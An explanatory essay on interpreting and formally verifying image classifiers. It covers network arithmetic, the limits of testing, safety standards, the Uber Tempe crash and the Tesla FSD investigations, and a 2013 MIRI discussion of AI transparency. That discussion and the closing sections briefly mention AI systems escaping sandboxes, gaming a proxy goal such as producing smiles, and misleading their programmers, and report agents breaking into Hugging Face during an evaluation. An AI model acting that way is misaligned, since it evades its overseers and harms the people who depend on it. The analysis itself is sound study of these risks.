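# Can powerful learned systems be made interpretable and formally verifiable? The case of perception classifiers

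## What does it mean to inspect or verify a perception classifier?

A perception classifier is a trained model that assigns labels to raw sensory input such as images. It might label a street photograph "pedestrian" or "cyclist", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "clear". In a car or robot, a classifier is usually part of a perception module, which turns sensor data into a description that other parts of the system act on.

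Nearly all current perception classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their numerical settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. Can a person look inside such a network and follow how it gets from pixels to a label? And can anyone prove that its behaviour stays within acceptable bounds, even on inputs that nobody has tried?

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine learning systems, illustrates both questions with a simple automated braking system. A learned pedestrian detector takes in camera images and outputs pedestrian classifications, each with a confidence level. A braking controller, written as ordinary deterministic logic, receives those outputs and applies the brakes when its rules require it. Engineers have known for decades how to check a controller like this one, but checking the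 detector is difficult.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. Nothing in that list marks where a person ends and a lamp post begins. The network must turn the list into a small set of scores, one for each possible label.

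It does this in layers, and each layer consists of many units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero, so that the unit's output is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output *a* is the unit's activation for that image. For example, a unit might take the brightness values in a 3 × 3 patch of pixels as inputs, with weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, and no bias. On an evenly grey patch, the products cancel and the activation is 0. On a patch that is dark on the left (0.1) and bright on the right (0.9), the total is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4. If the dark and bright sides are swapped, the total is −2.4, which the nonlinear function turns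 into 0. The unit therefore responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right, and to little else.

The units in the next layer take these activations as their inputs, and so on through the remaining layers. Without the nonlinear step, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

The last layer produces one score per label. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "background" become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network picks the label with the highest number. The arithmetic alone does not justify reading 0.84 as an 84 percent chance that a pedestrian is there. According to *Machine Learning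 for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, a model is well calibrated only if its claims made with probability *p* turn out true with frequency *p* in the field. Engineers have to check calibration separately, with extra data.

### Where the weights come from

In the edge example, a person could have picked the weights by hand. Computer vision used to work in roughly this way. Engineers designed the features (the image properties the program would measure), and a learning algorithm did only the last step. Deep learning automated feature design too. The turning point came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat all earlier methods on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs labelled by the object in them. According to the National Academies, ImageNet error fell from 26 percent with traditional methods to under 3 percent with later deep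 networks.

The weights start out as random numbers. Training then uses a large set of images to which people have attached the correct labels, a procedure known as supervised learning. For each image the algorithm computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the image above does show a pedestrian, the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17; if it shows a cyclist, the loss is about 2.17. Calculus then gives, for every weight in the network, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the algorithm moves each weight a little that way:

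w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size. The algorithm repeats this over the whole training set many times, adjusting millions or billions of weights. It rarely reaches a loss of zero. As the National Academies point out, even a network with zero loss on its training images is not guaranteed to have zero loss on new ones. Statistical theory provides bounds on the loss, but they depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

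AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type that dominated image recognition for most of the following decade. A convolutional layer slides the same set of weights across the whole image, so an edge detector learned in one part of the image works in every other part. A three-by-three filter over three colour channels needs only 27 weights, while a unit connected to the whole image needs 150,528. As layers are stacked, each unit covers a larger region of the image.

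A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for the image size above, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how much weight each patch should give to each of the others, then mixes their numbers using those weights. Distant parts of an image can therefore affect one another from the first layer on, and the mixing weights change with each image. Both types of network are built from sums, products and simple nonlinear functions, and training sets their weights.

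### Four activities that are easy to confuse

"Checking" a classifier can mean several activities that require different methods. Success in one does not guarantee success in another.

| Activity | What the engineer works on | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Testing outputs | Labels on a sample of images | "The detector misses about this share of pedestrians in conditions like these" |
| Explaining one decision | A single image and its label | "These regions of the image mattered most to this label" |
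| Understanding the mechanism | Weights and activations | "The network reaches its labels by this route, so it should fail in these situations" |
| Formal verification | The network as a mathematical function, plus a written property | "No input in the stated set violates the property" |

Testing is the main way to check a perception classifier, but it is limited partly by the number of images it requires. If a detector fails on a fraction *p* of images, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in a billion (10⁻⁹), an engineer needs about three billion test images without a single failure, all drawn from the same conditions that the car will meet. The National Academies compare an ImageNet error of 5 percent, which they describe as excellent performance, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that existing safety standards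 make possible for critical subsystems. They judge the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the first counts errors per photograph and the second counts failures of a whole subsystem. A car's detector also processes many frames of the same pedestrian, although its errors on successive frames tend to be correlated. Even with a generous allowance for these differences, the gap is several orders of magnitude.

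A test score can also be high for a bad reason. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence for bears. If the test photographs have the same snow in them, this shortcut won't lower the score. Explaining single decisions can help reveal it. The best-known tool for this is a saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that contributed most to the label. In examples reproduced in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), the map for a dog falls on the dog, while the map for a sailboat falls partly on the sea. An engineer who sees that has reason to suspect the classifier is relying on the background, and can test this by swapping the background. But a saliency map covers only one image and does not show what would have changed the label.

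Understanding the mechanism is more ambitious. Rudner and Toner compare a deep network with a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. The linear model has two main weights, each attached to a named quantity, so anyone can see how it makes predictions. They consider "black box" a slightly wrong description of a deep network, since researchers can see every weight and understand the arithmetic, but cannot link the millions of numbers to concepts that people care about. Researchers can produce images that strongly activate particular units, and these show lines in early layers, textures in middle layers and objects in later ones. These images fall far short of explaining what a unit computes, partly because networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions (superposition). Engineers routinely check the internals of the braking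 controller for errors and gaps in coverage. According to the National Academies, this is impossible for a deep network because, although it is easy to see that the network extracts informative features, it is hard to determine how those features are defined.

Safety engineers use "verification" for any check that a component meets its specification, including running tests, and "validation" for checking whether it serves its purpose. *Formal* verification is narrower. It is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input covered, where a specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs.

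Researchers most often try to prove that an image classifier is locally robust, meaning that its label for a given image stays the same under all small changes to that image. A perturbation invisible to the eye made AlexNet classify a school bus as an ostrich. Testing cannot rule out such errors because there are too many variants to check. If each of the 150,528 values in an image may go up by one step, go down by one step or stay the same, the number of possible variants has more than 71,000 digits. A proof has to cover all of them at once, for instance by computing upper and lower limits on every activation, layer by layer, and this can be done without knowing what any of the activations mean.

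A proof of local robustness for one photograph of a pedestrian does not cover the next photograph. It also does not show that the label is right, since a network that outputs "pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. The National Academies describe the classes of change that such methods cover as highly restrictive, add that the methods do not scale to large networks, and conclude that verification has to rely on testing instead.

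### Requirements first, or examples first

Developers of ordinary safety-critical software need more than good test scores to win approval. They follow a fixed order, which textbooks draw as a V. Down the left side, they identify hazards, write requirements and turn these into a design. At the bottom they write the code, and up the right side they check each level against the one it came from. A requirement for the braking controller might be that it must command full braking within 100 milliseconds if the detector reports a pedestrian within stopping distance at a confidence above a set threshold. A reviewer can point to the lines of code that implement this requirement, and to any line that implements no requirement. In this setting, "safe by design" means that the case for safety rests on how people built the software as well as on how it has behaved so far.

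A trained classifier breaks the chain of traceability near the top. In slides on their draft aviation standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE describe conventional software as designed by humans for humans, with source code traceable to functional requirements. By contrast, people cannot directly understand a learned model's design or trace its low-level details directly to a functional need. The March 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, described this change as a shift from programming to learning. To fill the gap, EASA proposed "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training process and the model's performance on unseen data. It also said that it would at first accept supervised learning only outside the highest levels of criticality, and the SAE and EUROCAE draft has a similar limit.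 In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully through requirements passed down from the system to its parts, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

The missing requirement is hard to write. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main safety standard for car electronics, asks, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", and finds that it does not capture the intent. The definition excludes someone in a wheelchair, for whom the car must also stop. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that case but leaves open what counts as a person in an image.

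Even a better definition would be hard to use in a proof, because the network's input is pixels. If a rule defines a pedestrian as something with a head above a torso above legs, the proof needs "head" as a condition on 150,528 brightness values, which is the same problem as defining "pedestrian" in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem and concludes that symbolic specification languages are poorly suited to pixel arrays. It suggests looser ones, such as models that describe a body as parts in a flexible arrangement, though even those take some of their content from training examples. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), robustness to small perturbations has a natural mathematical formulation, but what engineers actually want, a component that detects all and only the elements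 that affect control decisions, does not yet have one.

In practice, the training examples serve as the specification, but they cover only the cases they contain. Fitting a network to them does not verify it, because training aims for agreement with those same examples. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* nonetheless does not rule out learned perception. It recommends relaxing the demand for a complete specification and placing strict requirements on the data, which engineers can check. The National Academies similarly ask designers to specify the amount of training data and the dimensions along which it must vary. Car makers seem to use even looser requirements. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) doubted that precise specifications for every function of a self-driving system were feasible, and described working with high-level metrics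 such as safety and traffic comfort.

Requirements for the whole braking system are easier to write than requirements for its detector. For example, "the car stops short of the pedestrian" is clear, and *From Failure to Alignment* treats such requirements as explicit and checkable in a simulator. But that check relies on the simulator's record of where it placed the pedestrian, which is not available on a real road, where the camera supplies only pixels.

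## Is a perception module dangerous if nobody can inspect it?

Engineers can read a car's braking controller line by line, but not the pedestrian detector that feeds it. How much this matters depends on what the detector can do, and it only supplies labels to other parts of the car. It cannot apply the brakes, choose a route or stop anyone from switching it off. An unreadable detector might therefore be much less worrying than an unreadable system that makes plans, even though it could cause accidents like any other faulty part.

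Dario Amodei raised a version of this argument on 27 October 2013, in a conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. The other participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI; Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, edited and paraphrased for clarity, conciseness and privacy, so it records only approximately what each person said.

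### Safety from the ground up

Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety techniques to a project that had already built a powerful AI by other means. He thought the builders would need to have worked with a high level of concern "from the ground up". He knew of no way to turn a powerful engine made of arbitrary parts into what MIRI called Friendly AI, a very capable AI whose goals are good for people.

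Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about an autopilot's behavior choose a different architecture than they would if they only wanted something that worked with little design effort. He thought the fastest route to general AI was probably a huge patchwork of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which nobody would build if they were thinking about safety from the start. Steinhardt was less convinced. He thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later developers could add it.

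Amodei granted that developers do not build perceptual systems in a safety-conscious way, and that nobody can understand exactly what such a system is doing internally. But he doubted that an AI using these methods would necessarily be dangerous. It might perceive something wrongly, form a wrong model of the world and do something unexpected, but he thought it could very likely understand its perception module's limitations, and could build similar modules itself. He asked at what level the system's overall goals begin to matter if a developer stacks 80 modules like Lego bricks. MIRI seemed to be claiming that they matter at the very lowest level, and he did not see why.

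He then asked whether Yudkowsky would put a hypothetical vision module into a Friendly AI. In the scenario, Google sells the module within ten or twenty years, and customers use it to fly planes or steer robots. It is statistical, much like a neural network, and works about as well as the human visual cortex.

Yudkowsky's answer was closer to Amodei's view than his own opening position suggests. Although he wasn't sure one could do very much with the module, he was "basically happy" to include it if people understood the learning algorithm reasonably well, the learned parameters were separate from that algorithm, and the module made no policy decisions. An ordinary image classifier meets these conditions today, even though nobody can interpret its weights.

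### Parts that form beliefs and parts that set policy

Yudkowsky's answer depends on distinguishing epistemic components, which form beliefs about things like what is in front of the car or whether a theorem is true, from instrumental components, which choose actions. He thought designers could be less rigorous about components that only form beliefs.

Steinhardt's clearest example was a theorem prover. If all that matters is whether a proof is valid, its source does not matter, as long as that source is not a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox. He called this an extreme case. He said a designer can also treat a component as a black box when its outputs are not proofs, by using them without accepting them as final. With a pedestrian detector, for example, the controller cannot check the label "pedestrian" as it could check a proof, but it can compare the label with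 radar readings or the previous frame.

Yudkowsky became more nervous about components that produce policies directly. He described a program that mutates policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best the last thousand times. This program never produces a belief that someone could check separately. Its record in simulation may also be a poor guide to its first trial in the real world, because that trial is not drawn from the same distribution as ten thousand simulated ones.

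Yudkowsky worried most about policies that also control how a system modifies itself, because a mistake in one modification can permanently change the system's purpose, and each modification is another chance to make one. He had a similar concern about a motor-control algorithm, like the one in the human cerebellum, if designers used it to steer a system's thought processes in real time. He also would not trust a vision module that came out of a "boiling soup" of mutating programs, some of which had already escaped their sandbox. Amodei replied that Google was unlikely to build anything like that, if only because it would be bad design. Yudkowsky agreed that very few modern algorithms fit the description.

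His approval also depended on scale. He called statistical machine learning fine, and policy learning "basically fine" if nobody used it for self-modification, but only at the level of power available in 2013. The same algorithms on a moon-sized computer would worry him much more. He did not explain how this worry would apply to a pure classifier. One possibility is that a search through far larger networks could find some that plan internally, even though training only rewarded correct labels. Developers now train networks with vastly more computing power than in 2013, so his approval does not automatically extend to current systems.

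### The case for weak danger

Amodei's doubts and Yudkowsky's answers can be combined into an argument that neither of them set out in full:

1. A classifier has no plans. It reports on the world and does not try to change it.
2. Reality corrects false beliefs. If the classifier is wrong about the world, predictions fail and somebody or something notices.
3. The surrounding system can learn the module's limits and allow for them.

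If all three premises are true, an opaque perception module is only weakly dangerous. It can cause accidents, but it won't pursue goals of its own, and the accidents will reveal the fault.

### Harm without plans

An ordinary image classifier has no plans in any useful sense. Training rewards it only for matching labels, and people can be confident of this without reading the weights. Steinhardt made a similar point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. He said its reasoning is not very transparent, yet nobody expects it to create an army of nanorobots. Yudkowsky replied that this is because Deep Blue modeled only the chessboard and was not powerful enough to reason beyond it. On this view, a narrow task makes an unreadable system safe, and the reassurance weakens as the task gets broader.

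A system without plans or desires can still do harm. Yudkowsky once gave the hypothetical example of a bank whose neural network systematically rejects loan applicants with names common among Black people. The network isn't given applicants' race, but it uses something correlated with race. He later said that something like this had since happened, although he was vague about the details. The network does harm because the bank acts on its outputs and nobody can see the rule behind them.

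A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows in more detail how this kind of reliance can go wrong. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), with one human operator at the wheel. It hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the output of its perception software. The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

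| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
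| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but it never labelled her a pedestrian, and the wrong labels led to wrong predictions. The software predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a typical goal for objects with that label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's previous positions. As a result, it kept treating the woman crossing the road as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane.

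The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when only emergency braking could have prevented it. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had designed the software to hold back the brakes for one second in such situations while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert during that second. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. When the second was over, the permitted level of braking could no longer prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

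A rough calculation shows how much that second mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was moving at about 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the woman. A car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software allowed, the car would have needed about 27 metres, so it would still have hit her, but at less than 20 miles per hour. The Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. The actual stopping distances would have been longer, because brakes take time to reach full force and Uber's software also limited how abruptly it could apply them.

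Engineers could have found most of these faults without looking inside a neural network. People had written the rules for discarding positions and holding back the brakes, and could read and change them. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. The Tempe crash is strong evidence that a module without plans can contribute to a death when software and people rely on its labels, but weaker evidence that inspecting the module would have prevented that death. The log of labels does not explain why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but engineers could have made the car much safer without knowing why.

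### Does reality correct the mistake?

Yudkowsky said that his worries about superintelligence did not come from a fear that it would have a false picture of the world. With beliefs, he argued, "reality bites back". Suppose a robot starts out with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the theory that dropped objects fall upward. It drops a cup and the cup falls down, which is, say, 100 times more likely if the theory is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of those likelihoods:

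new odds = old odds × P(observation if the theory is true) / P(observation if it is false)

The theory has about even odds after one cup and a probability of about 1 percent after two. A robot that can't revise its beliefs in some way like this will soon be destroyed.

Values don't get this kind of feedback. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible will never observe anything that shows its goal is wrong, because the goal does not predict anything. Yudkowsky said that if a fault altered a tenth of an AI's values, the AI would have no obvious way to detect the change using the other nine-tenths. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs might fail first because of bad models of the world, which would link being safe to working at all. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but said it could work without being safe.

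The contrast is persuasive for an AI that keeps learning, but a deployed classifier's weights usually stay fixed until engineers retrain it. Feedback from the real world reaches it through crash reports and software updates, and only if somebody notices the error. In Tempe, the software had more than five seconds of fresh measurements, but discarded much of what it had gathered whenever the label changed. After the crash, which killed the pedestrian, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions. In the company's simulation of the same crash, a September 2018 version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

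Bayes' rule also can't help with a possibility that a system can't represent. If the odds of a theory start at zero, they stay at zero after any amount of evidence. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2013 that an AI with a hard-coded learning method might never be able to consider some true hypotheses. Uber's software had a much simpler version of this flaw. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported seeing people cross this way, so the company had the evidence it needed but its software could not use it.

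For some categories, even unlimited evidence would not settle which label is right. The transcript's example is Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman diagnosed as being in a persistent vegetative state, who died in 2005 after a long legal battle over her feeding tube. Two observers could agree about every brain scan and every prediction and still disagree about whether she was still a person. Yudkowsky called such categories unnatural. A natural category, in his sense, helps to predict things, so an observer who has seen three examples can guess what the fourth will be like. A badly drawn category leads to bad guesses.

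Steinhardt thought that an AI would form categories like personhood anyway, because it would need them to predict what people do, but that nothing would tie them to its actions. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would learn a category of things people agree with, which would include every way of fooling them. They did not resolve the disagreement. MIRI's summary lists Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei as thinking the category is natural, and Yudkowsky as thinking it is not.

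Most labels in a driving system look natural in this sense, since an object labelled "cyclist" will either move like a cyclist or not. But the labels also determine whom the car protects. If a detector labels wheelchair users "other", a controller that brakes only for pedestrians will not brake for them, even if the car's software predicts their movements perfectly. Only people who know what the label is for can spot this mistake. Other classifiers have labels that depend entirely on human judgement. When a classifier sorts images into pornographic and safe for work, the correct label for a nude painting depends on the standards of the people who supplied the labels, and no later observation of the painting will show that they were wrong.

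### Can the rest of the system learn the module's limits?

Amodei was imagining an AI capable enough to study its own vision module, which no car on the road can do. The nearest equivalent today is the combination of engineers, monitoring software and drivers around a perception module, and its record is mixed.

Uber's engineers did know that their system raised false alarms, so they had it suppress braking for a second, which made the car slower to react to real emergencies. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable, but found that it reduced safety, particularly in combination with the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

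Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone, and the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began to stop using radar in 2021, it added a "degradation detection" system meant to detect conditions that impair the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, and warn the driver. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into this system in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla developed an update, but according to the company's own analysis, it might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

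The investigation is still open. In March 2026 the regulator moved it to a more advanced stage covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla to describe any conditions of reduced visibility that the system cannot recognise. Nine crashes among millions of cars do not give a failure rate, and a list of crashes leaves out every occasion on which the warning worked. The regulator also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. But the cases show why it is hard for a system to detect its own limits. Software that detects poor visibility must work from the same impaired images, so it is another perception system that needs checking.

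Yudkowsky said that if someone draws items at random from a single barrel and the first thousand are fine, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace gives almost the same answer. After *n* successes and no failures, it puts the chance of failure next time at 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 1,002 here. These estimates hold only as long as the draws come from the same barrel. A detector's record on a thousand clear afternoons doesn't show how it will perform in fog, and someone has to notice the fog before they can discount that record.

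Often, the driver is the one who has to catch a perception module's errors. The regulator's July letter notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes how people become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly, a problem researchers call automation complacency. Its main example is a crash in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that the system was active. The operator in Tempe spent nearly a third of her trip looking down. People get little practice at noticing errors when a module is almost always right, so human supervision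 may get worse as the module improves.

### When one network sees and acts

All three premises assume that there is a separate perception module. An end-to-end system does not have one. It is a single trained network that maps raw input to actions. The difference is easy to write down:

- separate modules: label = *f*(image), then action = *g*(label)
- end-to-end: action = *h*(image)

In the first design, *f* learns from labels that people supply, and engineers can write *g* as ordinary code. In the second, the whole network learns from examples of good actions, such as those of human drivers. The network may develop an internal feature for pedestrians if this helps it drive well, but nobody has defined that feature or required the network to use it.

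Failures are harder to diagnose in a car driven by an end-to-end network. If the car does not stop for someone, it is harder to tell whether it failed to detect the person or detected them and failed to brake. The NTSB could answer that question for the Tempe crash because the software had recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment. A pure end-to-end network has no such record. Developers can add outputs that display detected objects, but the steering does not have to depend on those outputs, so a correct display does not prove that the car is responding to the objects shown.

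Developers already use this design. Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind announced in March 2025, takes in camera images and plain-language instructions and outputs movements for a robot. Tesla described version 12 of FSD, from 2024, as a single end-to-end network for driving on city streets that replaced a large amount of hand-written code. KSL pictured a car running version 14 in January 2026. The nine crashes are not evidence against end-to-end training, because the regulator's investigation covers every version of FSD and at least the fatal crash, in November 2023, happened before version 12 reached ordinary customers.

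A more general reason to doubt that perception will stay separate comes from biology. Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, contrasts two views of neural networks that recognise things. An engineer might see recognition as one tool among many, so that a machine with goals would need a quite different component to supply them. A biologist might point out that the brain uses similar cells for perception and motivation, and that the frontal lobe, which people associate with planning and will, probably evolved from areas that handled sensation in fish. On the biologist's view, a good recognition system might need only small changes to become part of a system with motives. Alexander calls his post uninformed speculation, and one reader objected that the visual cortex is among the simplest parts of the brain and a poor guide to the rest. Yudkowsky raised a similar possibility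 in 2013, when he asked whether Google's imaginary module worked like the human cortex. If it did, he would expect the same method to work for many things besides vision.

The biologist's view has some support from engineering. Vision transformers use an architecture taken from language models, and developers now use the same architecture to control robots. The same methods can produce a network that labels images or one that acts, depending on what developers train it to output, but this does not mean that an image classifier has motives. An end-to-end driving network sets policy directly, so by Yudkowsky's standards it belongs in the group that made him a little nervous, not the group he was happy with. It does not belong in the group that frightened him, because it does not modify itself. The AI incidents of 2026 also involved agents that used tools. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents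 broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### How hard is transparency?

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei replied that this seemed to be the "linchpin" of the debate. Yudkowsky agreed that it was important, but not that it was their only disagreement. He thought more effort on transparency would not be enough unless AI turned out to be naturally easy to read. He also suspected that they disagreed about how much would be lost if an AI's goals captured most of what people value but left something out.

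Yudkowsky cared about transparency because he was more afraid of programmers misunderstanding their AI than of the AI misunderstanding the world. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because, for now, this is its only way to make them smile. Its programmers see 10,000 good results and conclude that it is pursuing happiness. Later it finds a way to produce smiling faces directly and no longer needs to make people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, since an AI that understood people well enough to make them happy seemed unlikely to have such a crude goal. But the same thing happens on a small scale in image recognition, as with the classifier that relied on snow to tell bears from dogs. Yudkowsky also used the example of a network that has recognised its last thousand cats. He said that it is more likely to fail unexpectedly if nobody can inspect it to find out why it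 has worked so far.

Karnofsky separated the question of how hard transparency is from the question of how much developers will want it. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about the second as well. In his account of the history of AI, people find an algorithm that works and then try to interpret it. If that proves hard, they give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt thought that getting an algorithm to work and interpreting it were more closely connected, because programmers have to understand a system somewhat to debug it. Both had the impression that researchers had come to care more about transparent internals. Yudkowsky suggested that the old style of neural network, which nobody understood, had lost, but Steinhardt corrected him, saying that neural networks were "the hottest thing around".

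In computer vision, the following decade fit Yudkowsky's account of the history better. Developers adopted deep networks because they were accurate, and used them in cars and hospitals without being able to read them. Amodei was still arguing for better tools in a 2025 essay on interpretability. Yet a classifier should be an easier case than the systems that worried Yudkowsky most. He feared that people would be able to understand a superintelligent AI only through its own explanations, and that it might have reasons to mislead them. A classifier has no such reasons, and is hard to read because of its size and the way it stores information.

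The weak-danger argument is a reason to postpone this problem for modules that only report, but it is less reassuring for modules that are widely copied. A driver who misjudges glare doesn't pass the error on to other drivers, but a car company installs the same trained network in a very large number of cars. Those cars can all make the same mistake under the same conditions until somebody notices the pattern and works out how to fix it.

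## Why are the internals of a trained image classifier hard to read?

Anyone with a copy of a trained image classifier can see every weight, but seeing the weights is little help in understanding how the classifier works. Researchers have several explanations for this, some supported by careful experiments and others by little more than a plausible argument.

### No definition to read against

A programmer can usually make sense of unfamiliar code if they know what it is for. Suppose the code tests whether a number is prime. A prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, so the programmer looks for a loop that tries divisors. Once they find it, they can tell whether it is right.

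"Cat", like "pedestrian", is hard to define in pixels, so someone reading a cat classifier has no precise definition to check it against. If they find a unit that responds to dark curved edges, they can't tell whether it is part of a sound method or a mistake that happens to work.

People who can name a category often can't say how they would recognise it. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, a blog post about image recognition, Khurshudov (2015) admitted that he had no idea how to tell a leopard from a jaguar or a cheetah until he looked it up. A jaguar's spots form large rosettes with a small spot inside, a leopard's rosettes are smaller, and a cheetah has plain spots. People can use these descriptions, but "rosette" is no easier to define in pixels than "cat".

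Researchers face the same gap when they try to attach concepts to parts of a vision network. A language model takes in words or pieces of words, which are separate items people already use to name things, while an image is a continuous signal in which several meanings overlap. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference makes it harder to link a unit to a concept in a vision model and to check the link afterwards. The paper uses this argument to motivate a new method and does not measure how much harder it is.

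The missing definition makes it hard to judge whether an interpretation of a network is correct, but something else must make the network hard to interpret in the first place. Rudner and Toner's example of a transparent system, a salary model with two weights, is easy to read even though nobody has a definition of what a person should earn.

### A very long list of rules

Perhaps accurate vision needs an enormous number of rules. A commenter in an online discussion of transparent machine learning reached this idea by asking what a readable vision system would look like. The obvious candidate is a model of how photographs come about. It would contain probabilities for which objects appear, what pose an animal takes, where the lights are, what is in the background and how the camera is set up, together with a physical model of how light travels between them. The system would recognise objects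 by running this model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

A person could name everything in such a model, but the model has to consider a huge number of scenes. If 20 quantities described a scene and each could take only 10 values, there would be 10²⁰ possible scenes, and a real street needs far more than 20 quantities. A good algorithm would not try them one by one, but the commenter still doubted that such a model could recognise things efficiently, let alone learn efficiently.

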